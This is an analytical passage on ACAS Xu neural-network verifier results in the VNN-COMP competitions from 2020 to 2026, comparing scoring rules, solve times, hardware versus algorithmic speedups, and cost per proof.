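In the first competition, in 2020, each team ran its own program and reported the results. In 2021, Bak and colleagues ran all the programs on Amazon's cloud service. Each program ran on a machine either with or without a GPU, both costing about $3 an hour. Teams have had more choice since then. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, list three machines, and the next two competitions offered the same ones.

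| Machine | Virtual CPUs | Memory (GB) | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 | V100 |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 | A10G |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 | None |

"The same hardware" therefore means roughly the same budget. In 2026, nnenum ran on 64 virtual CPUs without a GPU, while α,β-CROWN had an A10G GPU and 32 virtual CPUs. Some programs on GPU machines may not use the GPU for ACAS Xu. NNV, for example, uses the GPU only for a method with probabilistic guarantees, and its star-set methods run on the CPU.

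PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA List, bounds the outputs with zonotopes and splits the inputs of small networks. It ran on the machine without a GPU in 2024 and 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). In 2026, its team switched to the machine with an A10G GPU.

The organisers allow six hours per benchmark, so each of the 186 instances gets 116 seconds. This limit was the same in 2021 and 2026. A program that needs three minutes for a proof gets no credit for it, so the competition provides little information about slow runs.

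### Subtracting the startup time

The organisers measure startup time by including trivial networks in the runs and taking each program's shortest time on any instance as its overhead. In 2021, they subtracted this overhead from all the program's times before awarding points. Since 2024, they have used it only to adjust the time limits. But the times they published for individual instances in 2026 must also exclude startup, because nnenum takes 0.9 seconds to start but has times as low as 0.01 seconds.

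A single startup overhead per program doesn't always fit. ERAN took 7.1 seconds to start with a GPU and 3.7 seconds without one, and in 2021 it used the GPU for some benchmarks but not others. ERAN scored 581.1 points to OVAL's 582.0 with one overhead for both modes, and 643.4 to 581.8 with a separate overhead for each. The organisers awarded two third places, partly for this reason.

Using the shortest time also makes the correction sensitive to one unusual run. NeuralSAT's overhead was 0.3 seconds in 2024 and 5.9 seconds in 2025. Startup may have become that much slower, but a run that ended early in 2024 would also produce this difference.

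### Points for speed in 2021

In the 2021 competition, a program earned 10 points for a proof and lost 100 for a wrong answer. Finding a violation earned 1 point if random tests or a simple attack had also found it, and 10 otherwise. The fastest program on each instance received 2 extra points, and the second fastest received 1. The organisers counted times below one second as one second and treated times within 0.2 seconds of each other as equal.

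| Verifier | Proofs | Violations found | Fastest or tied | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 138 | 47 | 155 | 1,910 |
| VeriNet | 138 | 47 | 117 | 1,852 |
| Marabou | 137 | 46 | 115 | 1,809 |
| OVAL | 138 | 47 | 98 | 1,794 |
| Venus | 138 | 46 | 94 | 1,778 |
| α,β-CROWN | 138 | 47 | 67 | 1,732 |
| ERAN | 125 | 46 | 24 | 1,506 |

nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN settled the same number of instances, so they differ only in their speed bonuses. Without these, each would have had 1,598 points. The bonuses say little about how much faster one program was than another. A program that took 0.1 seconds tied with one that took 0.9, and a lead of half a second was worth as much as a lead of a minute. The whole field collected 759 first places on ACAS Xu, which means that about four programs shared first place on an average instance.

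The top three programs all ran on CPUs. OVAL and α,β-CROWN, which used GPUs, settled as many instances as nnenum but were less often among the fastest.

A baseline called "randgen", which presumably tests random inputs, found 28 of the 47 violations. Counterexamples for more than half of the violated instances were therefore easy to find without an attack that follows the network's gradient. DNNF, which only looks for counterexamples, found 41 of the 47.

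### From majority votes to checked counterexamples

In 2021, programs could report a violation without giving a counterexample, so when two programs disagreed, the organisers couldn't simply check which was right. They considered trusting the majority, or counting an answer as wrong only if it differed from every other program's. They used the second rule for the published benchmark scores, and acknowledged that either rule could penalise a correct program. On ACAS Xu, the score of NV.jl, a collection of verification methods written in Julia, is consistent with five wrong answers, and the other programs' scores are consistent with none.

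A standard format for counterexamples followed in 2022, so the organisers can now run the network on the reported input and check the output. If two programs disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply a valid counterexample. The penalty for a wrong answer rose from 100 to 150 points after 2022, so one mistake now cancels out 15 correct answers. Since 2024, there has been no speed bonus, so a proof that takes 100 seconds earns as many points as one that takes a tenth of a second.

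In 2024, NeuralSAT and CORA, a verifier from the Technical University of Munich, lost points in these checks for correct answers that were in the wrong format. NeuralSAT's overall score was zero as a result. Brix and colleagues published a corrected ranking in an appendix.

In 2025, the organisers found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one computer and satisfy it on another, because the computers rounded differently. Kaulen and colleagues therefore published two rankings, one that required an exact violation and one that allowed a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The tolerance made more counterexamples valid, so some of the other programs' proofs were counted as wrong answers. Across the regular benchmarks, the number of wrong answers rose from 62 to 495, and nnenum and NNV swapped ranks.

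Ladner and colleagues explain that such a tolerance is risky because even slightly relaxing a property changes it, so one program can correctly prove the original while another correctly finds a counterexample to the relaxed version. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must therefore lie exactly within the permitted region. Its output may fall short of violating the property by up to 10⁻⁴, but a counterexample that needs this tolerance can't be used against another program's proof.

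Suppose a counterexample requires one score to be at least as high as another, but the organisers' computer calculates it to be 0.00005 lower. The program that reported the counterexample and a program that proved the property both get full points.

The new rules don't prevent all misleading results. Agate, a new verifier, received 46 penalties on ACAS Xu in 2026 because of a late bug in the code that writes out its counterexamples, though its search may well have found real violations.

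SobolBox samples inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and returns "holds" if the range it finds contains no violation. The true range can be wider, so this isn't a proof, and the tool's developer describes these results as unsound. SobolBox still received credit for 115 "proofs" on ACAS Xu and no penalties. The organisers don't yet check proofs, but they hope to require certificates eventually.

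### Results from 2020 to 2026

The table below covers five competitions. The 2021 and 2024 times come from Zhou and colleagues. I added up the 2026 times from the results for individual instances, so they are approximate.

| Year | Scored | Instances settled | Time for all completed proofs | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Teams ran their own programs | nnenum ahead of all other entrants | | |
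| 2021 | Yes | 185: nnenum, VeriNet, OVAL, α,β-CROWN; 184: Venus; 183: Marabou | nnenum 213 s | 5 |
| 2022 | No | 186: nnenum; 185: α,β-CROWN; 156: MN-BaB | | |
| 2024 | Yes | 138 of 139 proofs: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT | α,β-CROWN 281 s, NeuralSAT 1,317 s | |
| 2026 | Yes | 186: α,β-CROWN, PyRAT, Vibecheck; 184: CORA; 183: nnenum, NeuralSAT | PyRAT 235 s, Vibecheck 517 s, nnenum 740 s | 50 |

The leading programs had almost no room to improve their totals after 2021. Zhou and colleagues credit nnenum with 139 proofs that year, one more than the organisers do, so the scoring may have left out an instance. MN-BaB's lower total in 2022 is unsurprising, because it splits only ReLUs and can't take advantage of the networks' small number of inputs.

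Agate gave 46 of the 50 wrong answers in 2026, ACT gave 3 and nnenum gave 1, so the total doesn't mean that the leading verifiers have become less reliable. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, made its three errors on properties 5, 9 and 10, which all hold.

nnenum took about three and a half times as long for its proofs in 2026 as in 2021. Its developer had adjusted some LP time limits for ACAS Xu in 2021, and the 2026 entry came with changes to how it handles convolutional layers. Neither report explains the slowdown. It shows that a program's latest entry isn't necessarily its fastest on this benchmark, particularly now that speed earns no points.

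Vibecheck was new in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak, who also develop nnenum, created it in two months using the AI coding tool Claude Code. It combines most of the techniques from earlier verifiers, including zonotopes, star sets, α-CROWN, and branch and bound on a GPU.

### The fastest times in 2026

The median time in the next table covers the instances each program settled and excludes startup. The column after it adds startup time, giving the typical wait for someone who starts the program separately for each instance.

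| Verifier | Settled | Median (s) | Median with startup (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 183 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| PyRAT | 186 | 1.2 | 8.7 |
| α,β-CROWN | 186 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| CORA | 184 | 2.1 | 3.1 |
| Vibecheck | 186 | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 183 | 11.5 | 14.7 |
| Bright | 179 | 12 | 15 |
| NNV | 177 | 18 | 26 |

Startup takes about 80% of a typical run for α,β-CROWN and 86% for PyRAT. PyRAT has a shorter median time than Vibecheck when startup is excluded, but with startup included, a user would wait almost twice as long for PyRAT's answer. PyRAT spent about four minutes solving for all 139 proofs, and starting it 139 times would have added 17 minutes. Ladner and colleagues mention a batch mode as an idea for future competitions.

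Even without startup, much of the remaining time seems to be fixed overhead. On the proofs of property 3, α,β-CROWN took either less than 0.3 seconds or at least 1.4. Most likely, its first bounds are enough for some networks, and for the others it has to set up a search, which takes about a second even if the search is short. NeuralSAT took between 11 and 12 seconds for most of its proofs, whatever the property, so it probably completes some long step before it can report a proof. NeuralSAT's search is therefore not necessarily eight times slower than α,β-CROWN's, even though its median time was 11.5 seconds against 1.4.

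nnenum has much lower fixed costs, and its times depend more on the instance. For properties 3 and 4, its median was less than 0.2 seconds, compared with 1.1 for PyRAT. For property 1, with its much larger input box, nnenum's median was 5.0 seconds and PyRAT's was 1.5. Property 1 accounts for two thirds of the time that nnenum spent on proofs. A user with small input regions would probably prefer nnenum, and one with large regions would do better with PyRAT or α,β-CROWN.

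Finding a violation usually took less time than proving a property. α,β-CROWN found nearly all the violations in about 0.3 seconds, and NeuralSAT found most in less than 0.2 seconds. NNV took a little over 7 seconds for almost every violation, which again suggests a fixed overhead, since it tests a set number of sample inputs before it tries a proof.

### The instances that still separate verifiers

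Only a few instances are hard for current verifiers. In 2026, more than half of the 13 programs failed to settle each of five instances: property 2 on networks 3-3 and 4-2, property 3 on network 1-1, property 6 and property 7. The table gives times in seconds for some of these, and for property 2 on network 5-3. A dash means the program didn't settle the instance.

| Verifier | Property 2, 3-3 (holds) | Property 2, 4-2 (holds) | Property 2, 5-3 (violated) | Property 7 (violated) |
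|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 12.9 | 3.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Vibecheck | 18.1 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 1.5 |
| PyRAT | 13.1 | 25.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| NeuralSAT | 43.0 | 14.3 | – | – |
| nnenum | 67.0 | 67.9 | 14.6 | – |
| CORA | – | 29.1 | 44.5 | 3.5 |
| NNV | – | – | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The two proofs of property 2 are hard for every program, but the programs' relative speeds differ between them. PyRAT was about as fast as α,β-CROWN on network 3-3 but more than six times slower on 4-2. With so few hard instances, adding or removing one could easily change which program appears better at difficult proofs.

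Reluplex timed out on property 7 in 2017. In 2020, nnenum's exact method took 5,948 seconds to find a violation, and in 2026 nnenum failed to find one within the time limit. α,β-CROWN now finds one in 0.4 seconds. The property's input region is huge but contains counterexamples, so a program that searches for them directly doesn't have to work through the region piece by piece.

The results for property 2 also agree with nnenum's earlier answers on the two networks where Wang and colleagues disputed Reluplex's counterexamples. On network 5-3, seven of the verifiers discussed here reported a violation in 2026. The organisers checked every counterexample that year, so the property is almost certainly violated there. On network 4-2, six programs proved that the property holds.

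Newer verifiers are not faster on every property. Property 6 took Vibecheck 8.4 seconds, PyRAT 10.3, NeuralSAT 13.1 and nnenum 36.4. It took Neurify only 1.5 seconds in its developers' 2018 tests on an eight-core server.

Two new benchmarks in 2026 use ACAS Xu networks with other kinds of properties. Of the 50 instances in the "isomorphic" benchmark, α,β-CROWN settled all 50, PyRAT 40, Vibecheck 38 and CORA 32. On the original 186 instances, the totals for these four programs differed by at most two. The "monotonic" benchmark is less informative, because all 50 of its properties are violated and four of the five programs that entered found every violation.

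Another benchmark uses a program called ReluSplitter to make existing instances harder, including some from ACAS Xu. ReluSplitter changes a network so that more neurons are unstable but the outputs stay the same. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 120 instances, while PyRAT settled 94. The set also includes image networks, and most of PyRAT's failures could be on those, so this isn't clear evidence about ACAS Xu.

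### Why the overall winner may not be the best choice

α,β-CROWN came first overall in 2021, and nnenum came eighth. On ACAS Xu, nnenum came first and α,β-CROWN sixth. The overall score adds up the benchmarks, each of which is worth 100 points to the program that does best on it. There were eight scored benchmarks that year, mostly with image networks. nnenum earned points on only three of them, and ACAS Xu supplied 100 of its 184.6 points.

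ACAS Xu has even less influence on the overall score now, because it is one of 24 benchmarks in the regular part of the competition. In 2026, SuperSimple, which doesn't split at all, came ninth overall and nnenum came eleventh, although SuperSimple settled 92 ACAS Xu instances and nnenum settled 183. The overall score is a good measure of how many kinds of network a program can handle, but an engineer with small control networks doesn't need most of those kinds.

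The ACAS Xu scores are not much more helpful for choosing between the leading programs. α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and Vibecheck all received the full 100 points in 2026, since only the number of correct answers counts. nnenum received 90.3, mostly because of its one wrong answer, on property 2 and network 1-5. The times for individual instances are more useful, although teams can tune their programs to the benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say their program needs no such tuning, so its times may be closer to what a new user would get.

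## How much of the gain came from algorithms and how much from processors?

In 2017, Reluplex took 754,832 seconds, or almost nine days, to complete 130 proofs. At the 2021 competition, nnenum completed 139 proofs in 213 seconds, which is about 3,500 times faster. But Reluplex used a single core, while nnenum had a whole cloud machine. *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* lists two large CPU machines at about the same price, with 48 and 64 virtual CPUs. If nnenum had 64 virtual CPUs in 2021 and kept them all busy, the additional processors would account for a speedup of at most 64 times. That would leave a factor of at least 55 for better algorithms and faster individual cores.

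The true figure is probably higher than 55. nnenum's total includes four proofs of property 1 on which Reluplex had timed out, and many of its runs were too short to keep 64 processors busy. Two virtual CPUs also usually share one physical core, so 64 of them do less work than 64 separate cores would.

Bak and colleagues, who organised the competition, saw significant progress on ACAS Xu between 2020 and 2021, but said it was unclear how much of it came from algorithms, because the teams had used their own computers in 2020. Several groups have timed the same hard instance over the years, which allows a closer look.

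### Network 4-2 and property 2

Property 2 holds on network 4-2, so a verifier has to cover the whole input region. Reluplex reported a false counterexample for this case. The table lists the later results, and those for 2021 and 2026 exclude startup time.

| Year | Verifier | Hardware | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | All programs in Marabou's evaluation | Four cores for Marabou | Over 55 minutes, or out of memory |
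| 2020 | Neurify | Laptop | >600 |
| 2020 | nnenum, exact mode | Laptop, one thread | 655 |
| 2020 | nnenum, exact mode | Laptop, 12 threads on six cores | 125 |
| 2020 | nnenum, exact mode | Server with 48 cores | about 15 |
| 2021 | nnenum | Cloud machine without GPU | 6.4 |
| 2021 | Venus | Cloud machine without GPU | 10.5 |
| 2021 | VeriNet | Cloud machine without GPU | 41.1 |
| 2021 | OVAL | Cloud machine with GPU | 62.5 |
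| 2021 | α,β-CROWN | Cloud machine with GPU | 64.8 |
| 2022 | nnenum, α,β-CROWN | Cloud machines | Proved within the limit |
| 2026 | α,β-CROWN | A10G GPU, 32 virtual CPUs | 3.9 |
| 2026 | nnenum | 64 virtual CPUs | 67.9 |

The gain from 2019 to 2020 can't have come from more processors. Marabou ran on four cores and either ran out of memory or failed to finish in 55 minutes, while nnenum finished in 11 minutes on one thread of a laptop. The laptop may have had a faster processor than the 2019 machine, but it is unlikely to have been fast enough to make up for three fewer cores and also account for the shorter time.

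### The same paths on more cores

nnenum's developers ran the 2020 version on one thread and then on more, first on the laptop and then on a rented server. The program went through the same 484,555 paths each time, so the algorithm can't explain any of the difference.

On the laptop, which had six physical cores, running 12 threads reduced the time from 655 to 125 seconds, a factor of 5.2. The server had eight times as many cores and took about 15 seconds, a further factor of 8.3, which brings the total to about 44. The server's cores were also somewhat faster, so the number of cores alone probably accounts for slightly less than that.

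This is close to the best possible result. Enumeration divides well among processors because no path depends on the result of another. Even with all the server's cores in use, the program spent about 90% of its computing time moving sets through the network and the rest coordinating the threads. The running time kept falling until every physical core had a thread. Running a second thread on each core helped much less because the two threads share the core's arithmetic units.

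One thread took 655 seconds, and 48 cores working for 15 seconds provide 720 core-seconds. Using more cores shortened the wait, but the proof still took about as much processor time.

For an instance like this, the number of cores can determine whether a verifier solves it at all. With one thread, the 2020 version of nnenum would have needed more than five times the competition's limit of 116 seconds. RPM, another program that computes exact sets of outputs, had no parallel mode when it entered in 2021, and it timed out on this instance. That timeout is therefore weak evidence about the quality of its algorithm.

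### From 15 seconds to 6.4

nnenum's time fell again in 2021, but several things had changed. The program now tried relaxations before splitting, its LP time limits were new, and it ran on a different machine.

A rough calculation suggests that the new algorithm helped. The 2020 server could run 96 threads, so 15 seconds on it correspond to 1,440 thread-seconds. The 6.4 seconds on the 2021 machine correspond to 307 thread-seconds if it had 48 virtual CPUs, or 410 if it had 64. Processor time therefore fell by a factor of about 3.5 to 4.7, assuming that the threads were equally fast on both machines and that nnenum kept all of them busy. Neither assumption is certain. The published times also don't show how much of the effect came from the relaxations and how much from the adjusted limits. Measuring that would require running the exact mode and the competition version on the same computer,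 changing one setting at a time.

The differences between the 2021 entrants are easier to attribute because they ran on machines of similar cost. The three fastest programs on this instance all used CPUs. Venus, from Imperial College London, solves a mixed-integer version of the problem with the commercial solver Gurobi. It also looks for dependencies between neurons, such as one always being inactive when another is active, which leaves fewer combinations to check. OVAL and α,β-CROWN had GPUs and took about ten times as long as nnenum.

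Debona is an even closer comparison, because it began as a modified copy of VeriNet and both ran on CPUs in 2021. VeriNet proved the property in 41.1 seconds, while Debona timed out at 116, so VeriNet was at least 2.8 times faster. By then VeriNet had a new rule for choosing splits that considers how a split affects the relaxations in later layers. Debona computed its bounds differently, with separate slopes for the upper and lower ones. The gap is very likely due to software, but we can't tell which of these differences mattered more.

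Marabou, ERAN and NV.jl also reached the time limit, as did DNNF, which can't produce proofs.

### How α,β-CROWN and nnenum changed places

Between 2021 and 2026, α,β-CROWN's time on this instance fell from 64.8 to 3.9 seconds, a factor of about 17. Part of this could come from hardware. Its developers noted in 2021 that the GPU machine had weak CPUs. The two GPU machines available in 2022 had a V100 with 8 virtual CPUs and an A10G with 32, and α,β-CROWN has since used the A10G. If it ran on a V100 in 2021, its GPU's peak speed has roughly doubled. It may also have four times as many virtual CPUs, but these would help little because the main calculation runs on the GPU.

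Most of the factor of 17 must therefore come from changes to the program. In 2021 its developers described a search that uses β-CROWN to enforce the constraints from ReLU splits, but did not mention input splitting. The 2023 settings for ACAS Xu split only the inputs. Brix and colleagues list a better input-splitting algorithm and better use of the GPU among the new features in 2024. Relaxed clipping came a year later and, on average, nearly halved the time for ACAS Xu proofs. The 2021 description may have left out a special mode for small networks, so the switch to input splitting could be older than it appears.

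nnenum became about 11 times slower over the same period, although it had 64 virtual CPUs in 2026. These correspond to about 32 physical cores. At 720 core-seconds, the exact method from 2020 should take about 23 seconds on such a machine, so the 2026 entry took three times as long as simply going through every path. It may have spent its time on relaxations that failed to prove anything, or it may not have used all the processors. Whatever the reason, newer hardware does not guarantee a shorter time.

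Comparing nnenum's solve times from 2021 and 2022 may not isolate the effect of hardware. The competition reports list the same version of nnenum for both years, but the 2022 description mentions a new feature, so the organisers may have carried over the old version number by mistake.

PyRAT moved to a GPU machine in 2026, but according to *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)*, its protection against rounding errors applies only when it runs on a CPU. If PyRAT used the GPU for ACAS Xu, the runs timed before and after the move differ in that protection as well as in hardware.

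### Marabou on one core and on eight

Marabou gained much less from additional cores than nnenum did. Marabou's developers published solve times on one core and on eight for the 180 instances of properties 1 to 4. Here each timeout counts as one hour, the limit in those tests.

| Version | Cores | Settled | Total time (s) | Speedup | Core-seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 1 | 141 | 215,000 | 1 | 215,000 |
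| ReLU splitting | 8 | 170 | 86,000 | 2.5 | 688,000 |
| Input splitting | 8 | 175 | 72,000 | 3.0 | 575,000 |

The sequential version also splits on ReLUs, so the row for ReLU splitting comes closest to showing the effect of the extra cores alone. Switching to input splitting on the same eight cores gave only a further 1.2-fold speedup.

The real speedup from eight cores is probably larger than 2.5. The sequential version left 39 instances unsettled, and some of them might have taken many hours, but the table includes only one hour for each. Still, Marabou is at a clear disadvantage to nnenum when run in parallel, because it loses most of the work on every attempt that times out, while nnenum's threads continue from the sets they already have.

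### Gains that extra cores can't explain

In several published comparisons, core counts can explain little or none of the speedup. BaBSB matched Reluplex's share of settled instances in about a hundredth of the time with each running on one core, though BaBSB's LP solver may have helped. Changes to nnenum made one proof of property 3 about 16 times faster on a single thread, before parallel processing was added.

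The published comparisons with Reluplex don't include single-core runs of ReluVal or Neurify. But Neurify ran on eight cores, which can make proofs at most about eight times faster. Dividing its geometric mean speedup of 1,196 over Reluplex by eight leaves a factor of about 150 that the extra cores don't account for. For property 6, where Neurify was 148,872 times faster, the remaining factor is more than 18,000.

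Faster individual cores could explain some of what remains. Reluplex itself provides a way to check, because its own developers, ReluVal's developers and Yang and colleagues ran it on different computers between 2017 and 2020. (Yang and colleagues tested three more networks per property, but these should have added little time.)

On properties 3 and 4, the slowest of the three totals is less than 25% above the fastest, and the times don't fall steadily from year to year. So single-core speed made very little difference in the years when solve times fell most. It may have mattered more by 2026, but the published results don't include a recent Reluplex run to test this.

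### What a proof costs

Cloud prices make it possible to compare a program that uses many CPU cores with one that uses a GPU. A run costs the machine's hourly price, about $3 for either type in 2021, multiplied by the run time in hours.

The result files in VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results* give nnenum's full time on network 4-2 with property 2 as 7.374 seconds, including one second of startup. The proof therefore cost

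$3 × 7.374 / 3,600 = $0.0061,

or about 0.6 cents. The next table repeats the calculation for the other programs. For 2026, it assumes that the price is still about $3.

| Verifier | Year | Time with startup (s) | Cost (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 2021 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Venus | 2021 | 12.2 | 1.0 |
| VeriNet | 2021 | 43.3 | 3.6 |
| OVAL | 2021 | 67.6 | 5.6 |
| α,β-CROWN | 2021 | 70.9 | 5.9 |
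| α,β-CROWN | 2026 | 9.5 | 0.8 |
| nnenum | 2026 | 68.8 | 5.7 |

A run that reached the limit of 116 seconds cost 9.7 cents and produced no proof. In 2021 nnenum was the cheapest of these programs and α,β-CROWN the most expensive, but by 2026 each cost almost exactly what the other had in 2021. With equal hourly prices, the programs rank the same by cost as by time.

Startup time adds a lot to the cost of the cheaper runs and accounts for more than half of α,β-CROWN's cost in 2026. The organisers of the 2022 competition argued that times without startup are closer to real use, because users typically check many instances without restarting the program. Without startup, α,β-CROWN's proof cost about 0.3 cents in 2026.

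The same method compares Reluplex and nnenum more fairly over the whole benchmark, because it includes the cost of all nnenum's processors. On a machine with 64 virtual CPUs, each CPU costs about 4.7 cents an hour. If 64 copies of Reluplex could run on the machine without slowing each other down, its 130 proofs would take about 210 processor-hours and cost $9.80, or 7.6 cents each. nnenum's 139 proofs used a whole machine for 213 seconds and cost about 18 cents in total, or 0.13 cents each.
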